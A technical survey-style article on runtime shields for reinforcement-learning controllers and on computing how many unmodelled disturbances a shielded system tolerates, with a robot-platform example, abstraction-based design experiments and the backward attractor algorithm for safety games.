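# How many unmodelled disturbances a runtime shield for a learned controller can tolerate

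## Background: shields, games on graphs and disturbances

A shield is a runtime component that checks each of a controller's actions before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces those that would violate a formal rule. Much current work on shields concerns learned controllers, whose decision logic no one wrote by hand or can inspect line by line. The shield's proof of correctness applies to a model of the system, typically a finite graph that lists the possible results of every action. In a real system, a wheel can slip, a gust can push a drone sideways, or an actuator can jam, so an action that the shield approved can have a result that the model doesn't list. One branch of the theory of games on graphs studies such disturbances, and assigns to each state the number of them that a controller can absorb before the rule is violated.

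### Learned policies and what training leaves open

A learned policy is a trained controller, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. It is typically trained by reinforcement learning. An agent (the program in training) picks an action, its environment returns a reward and a new observation, and over many episodes the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines the objective as maximising the expected value of R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count.

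An expected value is an average, so a state that the policy meets once in a million episodes barely changes it. A policy can therefore score close to the maximum and still do something disastrous in that state. Designers can penalize unsafe actions, but this shifts the average without guaranteeing safety in every state. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has to try actions with unknown consequences while it explores, and that even when it only takes the best action it knows, nothing guarantees that the action is safe.

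Testing narrows the gap but does not close it. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the state spaces are too large to test exhaustively. Testers therefore have to search for failures, and the better the agent, the less there is to guide the search. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives the example of Cart Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Every successful run earns the same reward, so the rewards do not indicate where a rare failure might lie. *DreamTest* (2026) still found new failures in fully trained agents on all three of its benchmarks. Its experiments reran the agent on each candidate configuration and counted only failures that were not already in the training log.

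### What a shield does

Shields predate their use in machine learning. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, designed them for hardware too complex to verify. Their introductory example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may be an elaborate program with sensors, pedestrian buttons and a timetable, but the rules it must obey are short: the two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A shield reads the controller's input and output at every step. If the output is green for both roads, the shield changes at least one light to red. It lets legal outputs through unchanged.

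A device that always showed red to everyone would satisfy all three rules, but no traffic would move. Bloem and colleagues therefore require both correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the controller and the shield together always satisfy the rules. Minimum interference means that the shield changes the controller's output only when it must, and as little as possible. For a learned policy, the second requirement matters at least as much as the first, because the policy's skill is the reason for using it.

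A shield must look more than one step ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. The states from which the fall is unavoidable must therefore be computed in advance from a model of the environment. In the workflow of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this computation runs once, offline, before training starts. At runtime, the shield either gives the policy a list of safe actions or overwrites an unsafe choice.

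All of the shield's guarantees are relative to that model. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but not that a vision system classifies an object correctly. They add that if the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the system out of it.

### The arena, the players and the rule

A shield is computed by solving a game. This is the method of reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a formal rule. *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) is a textbook on the theory. A small invented example illustrates the definitions.

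A delivery robot works on a raised platform with three squares, numbered 1 to 3 by distance from the edge. Position 0 is the floor below, and the robot cannot get back up from it. From each square the robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square, and from square 1 it can also drive off the edge. Beyond square 3 there is a gate. When the robot drives into the gate, a human operator sends it back to square 2 or 3.

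The arena is the finite directed graph on which the game takes place. It consists of a set V of vertices and a set E of edges, with V divided into the vertices V₀ of the controller player (Player 0 in the literature) and the vertices V₁ of the environment player (Player 1). Here the controller player moves at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the environment player moves at the gate. Every vertex needs at least one outgoing edge so that the game never gets stuck. The floor's only outgoing edge leads back to itself.

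A play is an infinite sequence of vertices in which the owner of each vertex chooses the next one, such as 3, gate, 2, 3, gate, 3, and so on. The controller player tries to make the play satisfy the rule, and the environment player tries to make it break the rule. The operator at the gate need not be hostile, but treating the operator as an opponent gives a guarantee that holds whatever the operator does.

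A safety objective is the rule never to visit a given set of unsafe vertices. On the platform, the unsafe set is {0} and the rule is "never fall". Rules about the order of events also fit this form once the designer enlarges the graph. For example, enforcing the red phase at the traffic light requires each vertex to record which road had green last. Bloem and colleagues add this record with a small automaton that has one state for each situation and an error state to avoid.

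Some rules are not of this kind. For example, a violation of "pass the gate again and again" can't be established from any finite stretch of a play, because the robot might still pass the gate later. A parity objective can express such rules. The designer labels every vertex with a non-negative whole number, its colour, and the controller player wins if the highest colour seen infinitely often is even. Suppose the gate has colour 2 and everything else has colour 1. A play that passes the gate infinitely often has 2 as its highest recurring colour and wins, while any other play, including one that ends on the floor, has only 1 and loses. Parity objectives can encode every omega-regular rule (roughly, every rule on infinite sequences that a finite automaton can check) if the designer extends the arena with the automaton.

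A strategy specifies which edge a player takes after each possible history of the play. It is positional if the choice depends only on the current vertex. For example, the strategy Hold, "from 1 go to 2, from 2 go to 3, on 3 hold", is positional. Patrol, which replaces the last instruction with "on 3, drive into the gate", is also positional. A strategy that enters the gate only on every second arrival at square 3 is not positional, because the robot has to remember whether it entered the gate on its previous arrival.

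A strategy wins from a vertex if every play that starts there and follows the strategy satisfies the rule. A player's winning region is the set of vertices from which that player has a winning strategy. For the rule "never fall", the controller player's winning region is 1, 2, 3 and the gate, and the environment player's is the floor. In parity and safety games, every vertex is in exactly one player's winning region. Whichever player wins from a vertex can do so with a positional strategy, a theorem that *An Optimal Value Iteration Algorithm for Parity Games* (2018) credits to Emerson and Jutla in 1991.

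An ordinary shield keeps the system in the winning region. A permissive shield allows a set of actions at each state and lets the learned policy choose among them. On this platform, it would forbid only the step from square 1 to the floor, because every other action keeps the robot in the winning region. Under that shield, the robot may stay on square 1 indefinitely, and it never falls as long as every movement goes as intended.

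### Disturbance edges

Suppose now that the wheels sometimes slip, and that a slip moves the robot one square nearer the drop, whatever it was trying to do. To represent this, the designer adds a set D of disturbance edges to the arena, here 3→2, 2→1 and 1→0. Every disturbance edge starts at a vertex of the controller player. The play normally follows the controller player's chosen move, but occasionally follows a disturbance edge instead.

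The environment player does not control the slips, because it would use one at every turn. Three slips in a row take the robot from square 3 to the floor, so the controller player would lose from every position and synthesis would return that no controller exists. That result is useless if slips are rare. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2019), in *Synthesizing optimally resilient controllers*, give this reason for not letting the opponent control disturbances. They treat a disturbance as a rare event and make no assumption about its frequency or distribution.

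An alternative to counting slips is to give each one a probability. Könighofer and colleagues recommend this for faulty sensors and actuators because they consider ignoring the faults too optimistic and assuming constant failure too pessimistic. They let components fail with some probability and have the shield keep the risk of a bad state below a threshold. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, agree that assuming constant failure is too pessimistic, but object that probabilities average over behaviours and so hide how fragile a particular decision is. When the failure rate is reliably known, a probability is more informative than a count because it measures risk directly. For rare faults, however, the rate is often the hardest thing to obtain, and Neider and colleagues add that building a realistic disturbance model into the game can make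 the graph too large to solve. A count of tolerated failures doesn't require the rate, but it can't be converted into a risk without one.

These events are usually called "unmodelled intermittent disturbances". "Unmodelled" refers only to when disturbances occur, since the designer models where they lead by including every disturbance edge in the graph. If the wheels can slip two squares at once, the edges 3→1 and 2→0 belong in D, and leaving them out makes every result too favourable. On the platform, the robot would appear to survive two slips from square 3 when it could be sure of surviving only one.

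### Resilience

Once a game has disturbance edges, a play must record which steps were disturbances. Neider and colleagues write it as a sequence of pairs (v₀, b₀)(v₁, b₁)(v₂, b₂)…, where the bit bⱼ is 1 if the play reached vⱼ along a disturbance edge and 0 otherwise. The number of disturbances in a play ρ, written #d(ρ), is the number of ones, which may be infinite. The rule does not depend on the bits, so a fall counts the same whether the robot slipped or drove off.

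The strategy does not see the bits either, but it does not need to. A robot that meant to hold on square 3 and finds itself on square 2 can infer that it slipped. If a slip takes the robot to the square it meant to reach, the slip makes no difference.

The possible amounts of tolerance are the numbers 0, 1, 2, … followed by two more values: ω, which is larger than every finite number, and ω+1, which is larger still. For any α among these values, a strategy σ of the controller player is α-resilient from a vertex v if the controller player wins every play ρ that starts in v, follows σ except where a disturbance intervenes, and has #d(ρ) < α. The resilience of the vertex is the best that any strategy can do there:

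r(v) = sup { α : the controller player has an α-resilient strategy from v }.

Because the inequality is strict, resilience k means that the controller can survive k−1 disturbances, but k badly placed ones can defeat it. Resilience 1 means that the controller satisfies the rule if no disturbance occurs, but a single disturbance can defeat it. Resilience 0 means that the controller player loses even without a disturbance.

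| Resilience | What the controller can survive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it loses even without disturbances | The floor |
| 1 | Undisturbed play only | Square 1: one slip and the robot falls |
| k, for k ≥ 2 | Any k−1 disturbances, but not every case of k | Square 3, with k = 3: any two slips |
| ω | Any finite number, but not infinitely many | A fault that does harm only if it keeps coming back |
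| ω+1 | Infinitely many | A state from which no fault can ever lead to harm |

Neider and colleagues illustrate the upper end of the scale with a story in which a father repeatedly asks Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. If Alice goes herself, nothing can go wrong, so infinitely many disturbances would be tolerable because none can occur. If she sends the older of her brothers, their father may get angry, which is bearable any finite number of times but not infinitely often, so this plan has resilience ω. If she sends the younger brother, he may drop the jug, and a single drop is enough to fail. In a model without disturbances, the three plans are equally good, since the water arrives each time.

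The scale is simpler for safety rules. In *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann (2019) proved that the value ω cannot occur in a safety game where every vertex has only finitely many outgoing edges. Every finite graph meets this condition, so a safety rule on a finite graph tolerates either a fixed finite number of disturbances or any number, even infinitely many.

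In the platform example, Hold and Patrol both win from square 3 under the rule "never fall". Classical game theory does not rank one above the other, but they differ in resilience. Under Hold, the robot falls only after three slips, so Hold is 3-resilient from square 3. Under Patrol, the robot drives into the gate, and the operator may send it back to square 2, where two slips are enough to make it fall. Patrol is therefore only 2-resilient from square 3. If the rule is instead "pass the gate again and again", Hold loses even without slips, and Patrol becomes the best available strategy. The resilience of square 3 drops from 3 to 2, although the robot and its faults are unchanged, because the new rule forces the robot to take a risk at the gate that it could previously avoid.

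Resilience counts disturbances over the whole infinite play and assumes the worst possible timing, even though no adversary controls them. A robot following Hold could slip once an hour for years and climb back to square 3 each time. Its resilience there is still 3, because three slips in quick succession would end the run. This value guarantees that the robot can withstand fewer than three slips, whatever their timing, but it can badly understate how well the robot does when slips are far apart.

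Definitions of resilience differ by one between papers. Grover and colleagues define the resilience of a strategy as the largest number of disturbances it can withstand, and its "breaking point" as the smallest number that breaks it. For a finite count on a graph without probabilities, their breaking point corresponds to what Neider and colleagues call resilience, and their resilience is one less. The letter k also has a different meaning in the k-stabilizing shields of Bloem and colleagues, where it is the number of consecutive steps for which the shield may deviate from the controller after a violation. This is unrelated to the number of execution failures the system survives.

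An optimally resilient strategy is a single strategy that attains the resilience of every vertex. Every parity game on a finite arena has a positional one, and computing it takes only polynomially more work than solving the game without disturbances.

### Two lines of work

Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis for reactive hardware in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning (preprint 2017, published 2018). *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016) introduced games with disturbance edges and showed how to compute optimally resilient strategies for safety rules on finite graphs, but left richer rules open. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2018, journal version 2020) solved the problem for parity games and a wide class of others. Later papers extended the idea to continuous systems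 and to infinite graphs that model programs with a call stack, and Grover and colleagues (2026) extended it to probabilistic systems. The shielding and resilience literatures have developed mostly separately, although Nils Jansen co-wrote both the 2025 overview of shields and the 2026 paper on stochastic resilience.

The ordinary shield on the platform lets a learned policy park the robot on square 1, where the first slip is fatal. An optimally resilient strategy would keep the robot on square 3, but it does not use a learned policy. To combine the policy's skill with the strategy's tolerance of disturbances, we must build a shield from the strategy and put it around the policy. How many disturbances can this combination tolerate, and what must be true of the graph, the sensors and the policy for that number to hold on the real machine?

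## Choosing the disturbances and building the graph

How many failures a shielded robot can survive depends on which failures the designer includes in the graph. In the platform example, the set D held three slips, chosen to keep the example small. For a real machine, the designer has to decide what counts as a disturbance, where each one leads, and which events belong to the environment player instead. Neider and colleagues leave general guidelines for this modelling step to future work.

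### Where errors enter the loop

At each step of a shielded loop, the sensors report a state, the policy proposes an action, the shield approves or replaces it, the actuators carry out the command, and the system arrives in a new state. Errors can occur at any of these points, but not every error counts against the shield's tolerance. The classification below is new analysis based on the definitions of a shield and a disturbance edge, and does not come from a published paper.

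A bad proposal is not a disturbance if the shield overrides it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026; an MDP is a model in which actions have random results) defines a shielded policy as one that takes only the actions its shield allows, so a forbidden proposal never reaches the actuators. If the policy on square 1 proposes to drive off the edge a thousand times and the shield replaces the action each time, the play contains no disturbances. This is convenient because it is hard to bound how often a neural network will propose a dangerous action.

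A command that the machine executes wrongly, such as a "hold" that ends in a slip, is a disturbance in the original sense.

Missed and late interventions are less obvious. The shield may crash briefly or answer after the deadline, so that the policy's proposal goes through unchecked. The policy could have proposed anything, so the cautious model adds a disturbance edge from the current vertex to every successor that the policy might choose. On the platform, this adds an edge from square 3 to the gate and some others, but all the resilience values stay the same because an unchecked move there does no more harm than a slip. Suppose the robot also had a fast gear that moved it two squares at a time. One missed check on square 2 could then send it to the floor, and the resilience of square 3 would fall from 3 to 2.

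How long a fault lasts also matters. A shield that is down for five steps can cause five disturbances, and one that never restarts can cause infinitely many. In hardware, a wheel that slips once fits the existing model, but a permanently jammed wheel changes what the robot can do from then on. The designer can represent the jam with a disturbance edge into a second copy of the graph, where the wheel is jammed and fewer moves are available. The jam then counts as one disturbance, because the second copy accounts for its lasting effects.

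Two faults can also occur in the same step. A play follows only one edge at a time, so if a missed check and a slip can coincide, D needs an edge to the state they lead to together, and they count as one disturbance. Grover and colleagues mention giving disturbance edges different weights as a refinement, so that the result is a total disturbance weight instead of a number of events. The double fault could then have weight 2.

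Finally, disturbance edges can start only at the controller player's vertices. Suppose the operator at the gate normally sends the robot to square 2 or 3 but might occasionally send it to square 1 by mistake. An ordinary edge from the gate to square 1 would let the environment player make this mistake every time. To count it as a rare event, the designer can insert a controller vertex with a single move just after the operator's choice and attach the disturbance edge there. A sensor that reports the wrong square is harder to model this way, because the robot has not moved anywhere unexpected and the strategy is choosing a move for a vertex that the robot is not on.

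### What the controller has to withstand

Counting disturbances over a whole play is one way to state what a controller must survive. It needs no failure rate, but it doesn't measure whether the controller recovers between disturbances. For example, a strategy for the platform called Stay keeps the robot on whichever square it occupies. From every square, the smallest number of slips that makes the robot fall is the same under Stay as under Hold, so both strategies are optimally resilient for the rule "never fall". But under Stay, a robot that slips twice in its first year remains on square 1 until a third slip ends the run, whereas under Hold it climbs back to square 3 each time.

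Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012), in *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, proposed separating the two by a criterion called k-resilience. A system is k-resilient if it can recover from groups of up to k failures infinitely often, provided that it gets a short failure-free period after each group. They model this as a game in which the controller proposes a move and a malicious opponent either allows it or substitutes a failure. Until the first failure, the controller has to stay inside a set G of good states. After it, the controller has to get back into G, while the opponent may use at most k failures in all. To find G, the algorithm starts with every non-error state, removes the states from which the controller can't win, and repeats with the smaller set until there are no more to remove. The opponent's limit resets to k each time the controller returns to G, so the guarantee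 holds indefinitely.

By this criterion, the best level on square 3 is 2. Stay does not reach it, but Hold does, because two undisturbed moves are enough to recover from two slips. This level agrees with the resilience of 3 computed earlier. Huang and colleagues count only the failures that the system survives, so their figure is one lower than that of Neider and colleagues, who also count the failure that can break it.

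The difference can be very large. Huang and colleagues consider an aircraft that operates for 20 hours, has one local failure every 10 hours on average, and takes 36 seconds to repair each one. If it can tolerate one failure per flight, the probability of exceeding that limit is 59.4%. If it can tolerate one failure at a time and recover, the probability is 0.2%. When the limit is three failures instead of one, the probabilities are 14.3% and about two in a billion. They assume that failures are independent, which would not hold for failures caused by a patch of ice or a software bug, and that fault detection and repair always work.

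Calling the disturbances "malicious" rather than bad luck does not strengthen the guarantee when their total is fixed, because a strategy that wins every play with fewer than k disturbances also wins the play that a malicious opponent with k−1 disturbances would pick. The two criteria differ in whether the budget is renewed. For example, a system of 2k+1 identical computers that vote on every output tolerates k broken computers without taking any action, but unless it repairs them, it has no reserve left for the next fault.

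*A Game-Theoretic Foundation for the Maximum Software Resilience against Dense Errors* (Huang, Peled and colleagues, 2016) recasts the analysis as model checking, the automatic checking of a logical formula against a model of the system. Neider and colleagues note that this approach models interaction more generally than theirs because it uses concurrent games, in which both players choose at the same time. They also note that it handles only safety rules and works with a fixed k, so finding the best k takes several runs. These runs were practical in the 2012 experiments, where the largest avionics benchmark, with eight processors and eight memory modules, took 135 seconds for one value of k.

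Both criteria require a list of faults. Engineers more often write down assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must meet if those assumptions hold. The usual format, GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), keeps synthesis tractable by restricting both to starting conditions, one-step rules and goals that must recur. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, and the specification assumes that the two never occur together. The shield is correct as long as that assumption holds, but its behaviour is undefined if high water and methane coincide. No controller could tolerate even one such event, because the guarantees would require the pump to be on and off at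 the same time.

A specification that requires the guarantees to hold only if the assumptions do is also too weak. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare it to a football coach who promises to win provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. Similarly, a synthesized system can meet its specification by forcing the environment to break an assumption, or can stop doing anything useful once an assumption has failed. They also describe a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 arrive, the specification permits the system to stop serving all of them.

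Ehlers and Topcu addressed this in 2014 by extending k-resilience to GR(1). As Bloem and colleagues describe it, the system must keep its guarantees as long as at most k violations of the safety assumptions (the one-step rules) occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for recovery. The method also reports which assumptions can be violated. Where tolerating one kind of violation means giving up tolerance of another, it lists every combination of tolerated violations that no other combination improves on. For a machine with several kinds of fault, this is more informative than a single count because it shows the designer, for example, that the robot can cope with a late position update but not with a jump. *Synthesizing reactive systems using robustness and recovery specifications* goes further by letting the user write the tolerated failures as a temporal formula, for example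 that misreadings never last for more than k consecutive steps.

A surprisingly high tolerance is a reason to recheck the specification, because it can result from a mistake there. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, describe a robot that has to visit a target region whenever it receives a request, without hitting an obstacle one cell away from the region. They expected the robot to tolerate one failure to move as commanded, but the analysis reported five. The environment could send a request only after the robot had signalled that it was ready, and the specification didn't require the robot ever to signal. The robot could therefore avoid all requests and stay well away from the obstacle. When Ehlers and Raman added the requirement that the ready signal recur forever, the number dropped to one.

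Other work on violated assumptions accepts some broken guarantees. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, extended a synthesis tool so that finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesizing robust systems*, ask for systems that recover from a temporary violation with as few errors as possible. These approaches suit a bus controller that can drop a request and carry on, but not the robot on the platform, because one broken guarantee means a fall from which it cannot recover.

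The approaches so far fix the strategy before deployment. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, let it change at runtime. In their example, a vacuum cleaning robot must keep visiting every room, on the assumption that every door keeps opening. An adversarial environment would close each door just as the robot arrived, which real doors do not do. The method therefore computes one strategy offline for every subset of assumptions that might hold. At runtime, a monitor for each assumption estimates how likely that assumption is to keep holding, and the robot picks among the stored strategies with probabilities based on these estimates. If some doors stay shut, the robot's behaviour converges to the stored strategy that visits as many rooms as possible. The proof requires that the robot's movements do not affect which doors keep opening, as long as the robot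 doesn't block them, and that the waiting times are bounded. In the experiments, convergence took a few hundred steps.

Those steps are acceptable for such a robot because it can visit a room tomorrow if it misses it today. A safety rule is permanently broken by the first mistake, so a guarantee that holds only in the limit is no use. Georgescu and colleagues adapt the shield itself, and their method covers safety rules. When a checker detects a violated assumption, the system pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and synthesizes a new shield. If no shield exists for the weaker assumption, the system also weakens a guarantee, as it would have to in the mine. This protects against the next occurrence of a surprise but guarantees nothing about the first, and it requires a machine that can pause safely. A tolerance computed in advance covers the first occurrence, provided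 that the designer thought of that disturbance.

Another option is to measure the size of disturbances instead of their number. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) looks for the controller that tolerates the largest disturbances while the system satisfies a rule over a finite number of steps. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) adds limits on how hard the actuators can push. This measure allows a disturbance of the permitted size at every step, so it suits wind or sensor noise. For rare but violent events it is pessimistic, as is assuming that an opponent controls every slip.

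For a shield that has to prevent irreversible damage, the most natural starting point is the number of rare disturbances it can tolerate. A designer can also require the strategy to return to safer states after each disturbance. The count still depends on drawing the disturbance edges correctly, and a machine that moves through continuous space has far too many to draw by hand.

### Two abstractions and their difference

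Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design*, generate the edges automatically. Their motivating example is a robot that serves coffee in an office and sometimes crosses spilled water, which makes its movements imprecise. A conventional design uses a single bound on disturbances. If the bound is large enough for wet floor, the model has to allow for water anywhere at any time, and the method finds no controller that always delivers the coffee. A controller does exist if the bound covers only dry floor, but its guarantee no longer holds once the robot reaches a puddle.

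The rule x′ = f(x, u, w) gives the system's next state x′ from its current state x, the control input u and a disturbance w. The method starts from two sets of disturbances. W_normal contains the disturbances that may act at every step, and the larger set W_high also contains the rare spikes.

The designer then divides the state space into cells and selects a finite list of inputs. An algorithm builds an abstraction, a finite graph that stands for the continuous system and covers all its possible transitions. For each cell q and input u, it collects every cell that the system could reach from some point of q under some disturbance in W_normal. Call this set δ_nor(q, u). The algorithm runs again with the same cells and inputs but with W_high, which gives a larger set δ_high(q, u). The disturbance edges are the difference:

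δ_dist(q, u) = δ_high(q, u) \ δ_nor(q, u).

For example, suppose a robot moves on a line divided into 10 cm cells. Normal disturbances can shift it by up to 5 cm in either direction, and spikes by up to 50 cm. The input is "hold". From the cell between 3.0 and 3.1 m, normal disturbances can leave the robot in that cell or in either neighbour, so δ_nor has three cells. Spikes can take it anywhere from 2.5 to 3.6 m, so δ_high has eleven. The eight cells in δ_high but not in δ_nor become the targets of disturbance edges.

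These edges depend on the chosen action, whereas those of Neider and colleagues depend only on the vertex. Suppose that the platform robot can slip only while its wheels are turning. Square 1 has resilience 1 if the edges depend only on the vertex, whatever the robot does there. With edges that depend on the action, the robot can hold on square 1 forever without risk of slipping, and the square's resilience rises to ω+1. The choice of action now determines both the robot's intended move and the disturbances that can occur during it. This is useful for a shield, which has to compare actions.

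Samuel and colleagues adapt the game algorithm to handle such edges. A designer who wants to use the original algorithm can instead enlarge the graph, using a translation that follows from the definitions. Choosing input u in cell q leads to a new controller vertex (q, u), which has one ordinary move and the disturbance edges to δ_dist(q, u). The ordinary move leads to a new environment vertex, where the environment player picks a cell from δ_nor(q, u). Both new vertices take the colour of q, so the rule is unaffected. The translation adds two vertices for every pair of a cell and an input.

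Missed interventions can also be modelled as disturbances, although Samuel and colleagues do not consider them because their controller has no learned policy to supervise. If the shield fails to act in cell q, the system executes the input u′ that the policy proposed. The designer therefore takes the union of δ_high(q, u′) over all inputs u′ that the policy could propose, and subtracts δ_nor(q, u). Using δ_high also covers a spike during the missed step. For a policy with many possible actions, the resulting set can be large, which makes the computed tolerance low.

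### Why the number is a lower bound

The abstraction allows more behaviour than the real system. If any point in a cell can reach the next cell, the graph allows that transition from the whole cell. The resilience computed on the graph is still a valid guarantee for the real system.

Suppose that cell q has finite resilience k on the graph, and that the real robot starts in q and meets fewer than k spikes. The robot's path corresponds to a sequence of cells. Each step with a normal disturbance corresponds to a transition in δ_nor, because the abstraction covers all such steps. Each step with a spike corresponds to a transition in δ_nor or δ_dist. The sequence therefore has no more disturbance edges than the path has spikes, so it has fewer than k. The strategy wins every such sequence on the graph. Since all the points in a cell have the same colour, the real path also satisfies the rule.

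The true resilience may be higher than the value computed on the graph, because the moves that defeat the strategy there may be impossible in reality. Coarse cells widen this gap. If the cells in the example on the line are 1 m long instead of 10 cm, both normal disturbances and spikes can move a holding robot to either neighbouring cell but no further. No cell can be reached only by a spike, so the input "hold" has no disturbance edges. The environment player can then push the robot a whole metre at every step without using up a disturbance, although a normal disturbance in the real system moves it by at most 5 cm. According to Samuel and colleagues, the controller approaches the optimum as the cells shrink. The finite problem always has an optimally resilient controller, but it is an open question whether the continuous problem does.

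The argument depends on two conditions that a designer must check outside the graph. Every spike must lie within W_high, and the sampling period must be short enough that the robot can't hit an obstacle between samples, because the rule covers only the states at the sampling times.

### The unicycle experiments

Samuel and colleagues implemented the method in RESCOT, which is built on SCOTS, an existing tool for abstraction-based control. They tested it on a simulated unicycle, a standard robot model with a position and a heading. Normal disturbances changed the velocity by up to 0.05 in each of the two directions of movement, and spikes changed it by up to a value d.

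In the first experiment, the robot had to reach a target beyond some obstacles through either a wide passage or a narrow one, which was on the shortest route. Both passages are equally safe under normal disturbances, so SCOTS sent the robot through the narrow one. RESCOT sent it through the wide one for both values of d. The table gives the number of different resilience values among the states and the computing resources used.

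| Tool | Largest spike d | Different resilience values | Synthesis time | Controller size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTS | Not considered | None computed | 1,453 s | 90 KB |
| RESCOT | 0.5 | 16 | 26,484 s | 115 KB |
| RESCOT | 2 | 3 | 2,948 s | 90 KB |

It takes many small spikes in a row to push the robot from the middle of the workspace into an obstacle, but only a few large ones, so smaller spikes give a finer scale of resilience values. A finer scale takes longer to compute. The run with 16 values took more than seven hours, about 18 times as long as SCOTS, while the run with 3 values took about twice as long as SCOTS. Much of the difference is probably because the algorithm works up through the resilience values in rounds. The controllers hardly grew, so the extra computation happens on the designer's computer before deployment and not on the robot.

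In a second set-up, the robot could win either by entering the left target and staying there forever or by visiting the right target again and again. Without obstacles, it could achieve either goal despite infinitely many spikes, and it went to the nearer target. When Samuel and colleagues made the left target smaller, only the goal of revisiting the right target could still be achieved with infinitely many spikes, and the robot went there from every starting point. The robot can return to the right target after a spike pushes it out, but it can't meet the goal of staying in the left target if spikes push it out infinitely often.

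They then added obstacles, which required a fourth colour. Every state now had finite resilience, including those inside the targets, because enough spikes in a row could drive the robot into an obstacle from anywhere. The controller took the longer route to the left target to avoid a risky passage to the right one, but if the robot was already in the passage, it continued to the right target. This computation took 61,525 seconds, or about 17 hours, on one core of a large server. The unicycle has only three state variables, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a uniform grid is far from feasible for a robot arm with seven joints.

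In the passage experiment, the two RESCOT runs used the same robot, obstacles and target, but changing the assumed size of a spike reduced the number of tolerance levels from 16 to 3. Enlarging the set of disturbances can lower a state's resilience or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, because every play that was possible before is still possible. If a designer leaves D empty, every vertex in the winning region gets resilience ω+1, though the machine is no safer. A claim that a system survives two disturbances can therefore be checked only if it comes with the normal and high disturbance sets, the sampling period, and a statement of whether a missed intervention by the shield counts as one of the two.

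## Computing tolerance for safety rules

Once the disturbance edges are in the graph, a program can compute the resilience of every vertex by working backwards from the unsafe vertices. For safety rules, Dallal and colleagues' method extends the usual algorithm for safety games and runs in polynomial time.

### Working backwards from the unsafe vertices

The designer first turns every unsafe vertex into a sink, which has a single edge back to itself and no disturbance edges. This doesn't change any resilience values, because a play that reaches an unsafe vertex has already broken the rule. But it prevents an error if the designer uses parity-game software, with colour 1 on the unsafe vertices and colour 2 on the rest. Without the sinks, if a robot fell into a pit and climbed out, the highest recurring colour would be 2 and the software would count the run as a success. Samuel and colleagues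 made sinks of the obstacles in their unicycle experiments, where every normal and disturbance transition from an obstacle state led back to that state.

The main tool is the attractor of a set of vertices, which contains every vertex from which the environment player can force the play into the set without any disturbance. A program builds it by repeatedly adding to the set environment vertices with at least one edge into it and controller vertices whose ordinary edges all lead into it, until no more qualify. The attractor of the unsafe vertices is the environment player's winning region, so all its vertices get the value 0.

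Next, the program looks for controller vertices outside this region that have a disturbance edge into it. A single disturbance there can lose the game, so these vertices get the value 1. The program then computes the attractor of everything found so far, and any new vertices also get the value 1. It repeats both steps for the value 2, then 3, and so on, until a round adds no vertices. Every vertex that is still without a value gets ω+1. In their paper on pushdown games, Neider and colleagues write this as

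S₀ = Att(U), Sⱼ₊₁ = Att(Sⱼ ∪ Bnd(Sⱼ)).

Here U is the set of unsafe vertices, Att is the attractor, and Bnd(Sⱼ) contains the controller vertices outside Sⱼ with a disturbance edge into Sⱼ. The value r(v) is the number of the round in which v first appears.

A vertex therefore has a value of at most k+1 if a disturbance edge leads from it to a vertex with value k. Its value is at most k if the environment player can force a visit from it to a vertex with value k. On the platform, the gate gets 2 because the operator can send the robot to square 2. Square 3 still gets 3 because the robot doesn't have to enter the gate.

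Three facts about any vertex v with a value above 0 follow from this construction:

- If v belongs to the controller player, at least one ordinary edge leads to a vertex with value r(v) or more.
- If v belongs to the environment player, every edge leads to a vertex with value r(v) or more.
- Every disturbance edge from v leads to a vertex with value r(v) − 1 or more. If r(v) is ω+1, it leads to another vertex with value ω+1.

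If any of these were false, v would have entered in an earlier round.

These facts also explain why the computed values are the true resilience values. The controller player has a positional strategy that always moves to a vertex of equal or higher value. Under this strategy, only disturbances lower the value, by at most one each time, so a play that starts at value k and has fewer than k disturbances stays at value 1 or higher, which is safe. Conversely, from a vertex with value k, the environment player can force the play either to a value below k or to a vertex where one disturbance leads to a value below k. At most k well-timed disturbances therefore bring the play to value 0 against any strategy, and from there the environment player wins.

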